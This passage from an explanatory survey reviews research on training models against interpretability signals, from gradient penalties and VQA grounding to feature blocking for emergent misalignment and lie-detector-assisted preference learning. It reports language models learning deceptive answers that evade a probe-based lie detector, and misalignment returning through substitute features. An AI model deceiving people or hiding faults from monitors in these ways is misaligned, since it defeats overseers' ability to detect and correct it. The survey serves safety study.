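Researchers tried this kind of training on simple models long before they tried it on chatbots. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let an expert mark the parts of each input that should not matter, then penalised the model for being sensitive to them:

L = Σ −log ŷ(correct) + λ₁ Σ (A · ∂(Σ log ŷ)/∂x)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

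The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers, where ŷ(correct) is the probability the model gives to the right class. In the second term, A is 1 for the input values the expert marked as irrelevant and 0 for all others. The gradient in this term measures how much the model's log probabilities, summed over the classes, would change if the input x changed slightly. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights θ.

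Ross and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate in training and 55% on the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, which is what the same network achieves on digits without squares.

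They could not choose λ₁ by the usual method of checking accuracy on held-back training data, because those pictures contained the same giveaway. They recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss. With a much larger λ₁, the network did no better than guessing.

A gradient is harder to evade than a probe because it directly measures how the output depends on a feature. But it can be zero even when the output does depend on the feature, as in the max(g, p) classifier. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their gradients can vanish for inputs the model classifies with high confidence.

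Ross and colleagues also used the penalty to generate models for an expert to choose between. They trained a network, marked the inputs it relied on most, trained a second network to avoid those inputs, and repeated the process. The expert could then compare several accurate models that work in different ways. On the digits, the second network already reached normal test accuracy without any labels marking the squares. By the last round, some of the networks' answers depended on the squares again. This method combines training with selection, since the penalty only produces variety and the expert still decides which reasons are good.

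#### Doubts about why it helped

Similar methods later became popular for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. These models often guess from the wording of the question. If most bananas in the training pictures are yellow, a model can answer "What colour is the banana?" without using the picture. Two methods, HINT and SCR, trained models to be more sensitive to the parts of the picture that people had identified as relevant. Both raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points on VQA-CPv2, a benchmark whose test questions have a different mix of answers from its training questions.

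Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong parts of the picture. Without either method, the model's test accuracy was 40.1%.

| Regions the model learned to attend to | Accuracy with HINT | Accuracy with SCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
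| Random, fixed at the start | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the rows are not statistically significant. The researchers then dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushed the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. This crude penalty gave an accuracy of 48.9% when applied to just 1% of the data.

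Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by making models forget habits learned from the training questions. With HINT, accuracy on those questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. On a related benchmark where the usual answers stay the same between training and testing, both methods reduced test accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. The human cues made the models focus on relevant regions more often than the random cues did. Even with the human cues, only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on a region that people considered important.

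Better behaviour after training on a signal is weak evidence that the signal caused the improvement. To check, a developer needs to run the same training with a meaningless signal and compare the results.

### Blocking features in language models

A language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving incorrect financial advice, can start to behave badly on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to let a model learn the narrow task without this wider damage. The test is demanding because the model should become worse in one area and stay the same everywhere else.

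They began by comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy that had become misaligned. Among the sparse autoencoder features that had changed most, they looked for those that could cause misalignment when they steered the original model and reduce it when they steered the copy the other way. They selected 20 features and trained the original model again with the loss

L = task loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ(base))²

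where zₖ is the strength of feature k in the model under training and zₖ(base) is its strength in a frozen copy of the original. The penalty applies only when a feature becomes stronger than it was in the original. For features that weaken as a model becomes misaligned, the two terms change places.

After training on financial advice without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of a separate set of general prompts. With λ at 1,000, the rate was 21%. At 100,000 it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Also freezing all the layers after the one with the penalty worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with little loss of coherence.

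The same 20 features worked in other areas. At one setting, the penalty removed an average of 93% of the misalignment across six subjects, including health advice and insecure code. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran the kind of control that the earlier work on images lacked. Penalising random features, or just the features that had changed most, removed some of the misalignment at best. This is good evidence that the choice of features mattered. Their method also offered a better balance of safety and task performance than four alternatives:

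- preventative steering
- steering the finished model
- asking for the bad behaviour openly in the training prompts, so that the model doesn't adopt it in general
- penalising any departure from the original model's output probabilities

They did not include concept ablation fine-tuning in this comparison.

All these results come from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. Their evidence suggests that the model had come to rely on other features that serve a similar purpose. When they found and blocked some of these features as well, misalignment stayed lower. They noticed its return because they kept testing the model's answers, and a developer who monitored only the original 20 features could easily have missed it.

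### Training with a lie detector

Deception is a harder case because lying can earn a higher reward. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies what happens when a developer uses a lie detector to help label training data. In its scenario, cheap labellers prefer a lie if they don't notice it, so the detector flags suspicious answers for review by expensive labellers, who can recognise lies.

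The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an executive asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. The assistant's instructions mention that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer denies that there was any incident. The researchers used 5% of the data to train a probe on the original model's activations, then simulated labellers who valued the answers as follows:

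| Answer | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truthful answer | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

Under this scheme, the labellers chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these labels with two algorithms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers to each question, scores them with a reward model trained on the labels, and reinforces the highest-scoring ones. This gives the model more opportunity than DPO does to discover what scores well.

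| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Answers that were lies after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly once the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. The trained model then lied in more than 85% of its answers, and nearly all its lies got past the detector. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

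This threshold is surprisingly high given the rewards. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie chosen at random earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, which exceeds the reward for the truth only when t is below one-third. Under GRPO, lying became dominant at about twice that catch rate, so the model must have learned to favour lies that the detector would miss. The detector's average performance on the original lies was a poor guide to its performance on the new ones.

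Lying also depended on the strength of a penalty for moving away from an honest starting model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The strength of the penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

Cundy and Gleave conclude that using a lie detector in labelling is safest when the detector catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of data, the training algorithm involves little exploration, the penalty for moving away from an honest reference model is strong, and the developer uses separate monitoring to check whether the model has adapted. They also found that many of the evasive answers still had higher detector scores than honest answers. This is encouraging for such monitoring, because a stricter threshold would have caught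 those answers, though it would also have raised more false alarms.

The results may not hold for larger models. Probes tend to detect lies better in larger models, but those models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed. Giving GRPO a more accurate reward model generally produced more deception. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of the most advanced models could use a strong penalty for moving away from the reference model, since training for reasoning uses increasingly weak penalties. FAR.AI, where both worked, hopes that lie detectors can eventually help produce alignment as well as monitor it, but accepts that the research has not reached that point.

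### The dispute over using interpretability in training

Some safety researchers think developers should keep interpretability out of training, and critics have called its use there "the most forbidden technique". Their main argument is that it removes the last independent check. A developer who trains on a model's answers can still inspect its written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still inspect its activations, but one who trains on the activations has nothing further to inspect. If the bad signal then disappears, the developer can't tell whether the model's faults have been fixed or hidden.

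Goodfire is the most prominent advocate of the opposite view. Developers now train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and start again, which Goodfire compares to steering by a fogged-up rear-view mirror. It argues that fixing the data always involves guesswork, because nobody can anticipate every unintended lesson in a large dataset. It wants to break each weight update into labelled parts, such as "basic maths" and "talks like a pirate", and let a person or another model decide which parts to keep.

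Goodfire accepts that naive ways of training on interpretability signals fail. Its principle is "not fighting backprop", which means giving the training process an acceptable alternative instead of blocking something the model needs to fit the data. Its main evidence is work on hallucinations, in which a probe supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The probe read a frozen copy of the model, so changes in the trained model's own activations could not affect the reward. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell, that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

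This result contradicts the claim that training on a probe always ruins it. But a frozen detector does not guarantee honesty. Cundy and Gleave's detector also ran on the original model, and GRPO still produced evasive models when the detector missed too many lies. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the technique.

Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, to preserve an independent check. That works only if the two sets fail on different cases, and detectors that read the same activations often fail together. Researchers could test the idea on models with known faults, such as those in *AuditBench*, by training against one detection method, then measuring how much the bad behaviour falls and how much worse the other methods become at finding what remains.

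Critics also object that if a developer blocks every part of the model with a worrying label, the model may store the unwanted lesson in parts that have no label or a misleading one. Goodfire acknowledges that labels can become out of date as the model changes during training.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* takes a position between the two. It agrees with two of the critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, about the straightforward use of the technique in language models, but defends a wider programme of research. It draws an analogy with the human brain. People seem to react innately to the belief that a friend is suffering, even when the friend is far away. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to something inside the person's learned picture of the world, much as a reward can be based on a model's internals.

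Another, more general defence of training on internal signals is that every training objective, including human ratings of a model's answers, is an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and developers optimise such stand-ins all the time. Experiments are needed to show whether internal signals become unreliable more easily than other stand-ins. The answer may depend on details such as whether the developer keeps retraining the probe. Training against a fixed probe teaches the model to satisfy that one probe, so a new probe might still work afterwards. Retraining the probe every few steps pushes the model to become unreadable to any probe of that kind.

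The experiments so far support training on a signal in some circumstances. Such training is easiest to defend when the data leaves the model an acceptable alternative to the bad behaviour and someone can measure that behaviour without the signal. Emergent misalignment meets both conditions, at least in short training runs. Deception by a capable model may meet neither, because lying is rewarded and the signal may be the only evidence of it. It seems wiser to handle that kind of fault by rejecting models and repairing data, and to keep at least one good detector out of training.

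### When the right features still give bad behaviour

All four responses are meant to produce a model that relies only on proper features, but relying only on proper features is neither necessary nor sufficient for good behaviour.

Visual question answering provides some measurements. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, sorted answers by whether they were correct and whether they were well grounded, meaning that the model had based them on the relevant parts of the picture. These are the results for a model called LXMERT on a test with a different mix of answers from its training data:

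| | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well grounded | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Badly grounded | 36.2% | 40.1% |

When the test questions had a different mix of answers from the training data, the model got 73% of its well-grounded answers right, compared with 47% of the badly grounded ones. When the mix was the same, the gap was smaller, at 84% and 66%. This doesn't prove that grounding caused the difference, since some questions may be harder both to ground and to answer.

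More than a quarter of the well-grounded answers were still wrong. Reich and Schultz explain this by treating grounding and reasoning as separate requirements, so a model can base its answer on the right object and still reason incorrectly. The test was meant to expose shortcuts, yet about two-thirds of the correct answers were badly grounded. Rejecting every badly grounded answer would have removed most of the wrong answers but also most of the right ones.

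A model can also use a legitimate feature in the wrong direction. Ross and colleagues cite a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were at risk of returning to hospital. It treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In the data, patients with asthma had done well because they received better care. Asthma is medically relevant, so a check for forbidden features would have found nothing wrong. But a hospital that used the model to set priorities might have given low priority to some of its most vulnerable patients.

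The model's aim can also be at fault. An AI that aims to steal the diamond needs to know where it is, so its plans will depend on what is in the vault rather than on what the camera shows. It would therefore meet the standard that the camera-based model failed. Catching it would require a specification that covers how the model uses accurate information, and an internal signal for its aims. The auditing games suggest that such signals are much harder to find than a gender feature.

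Proper features can also stop working on new inputs. A profession classifier that relies on "RN" and "nursing degree" may do well on American biographies and fail in a country where nurses have other titles, even though relying on those terms would look proper in both places.

Reliance on an improper feature does no harm while the feature still predicts the right answer. The neural network that recognised aeroplanes partly by the blue padding at the edge of the image would keep working as long as every new image had the same padding. Removing such reliance can even make a model perform worse, as HINT and SCR did on the benchmark where the usual answers stayed the same. Before removing it, a developer should consider how often the feature will lead to wrong answers in use and how much damage those mistakes would do.

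The filter from the start of this section shows how much these gaps matter. It reduces the share of models that rely on a forbidden feature from 20% to about 5%. Suppose that half of the models that rely on the feature behave badly in use, and so do 10% of those that don't. The filter then reduces the share of models that behave badly only from 18% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%) to 12%. Nearly four-fifths of the models that still behave badly don't rely on the feature, and even a perfect filter would leave 10% of models behaving badly.
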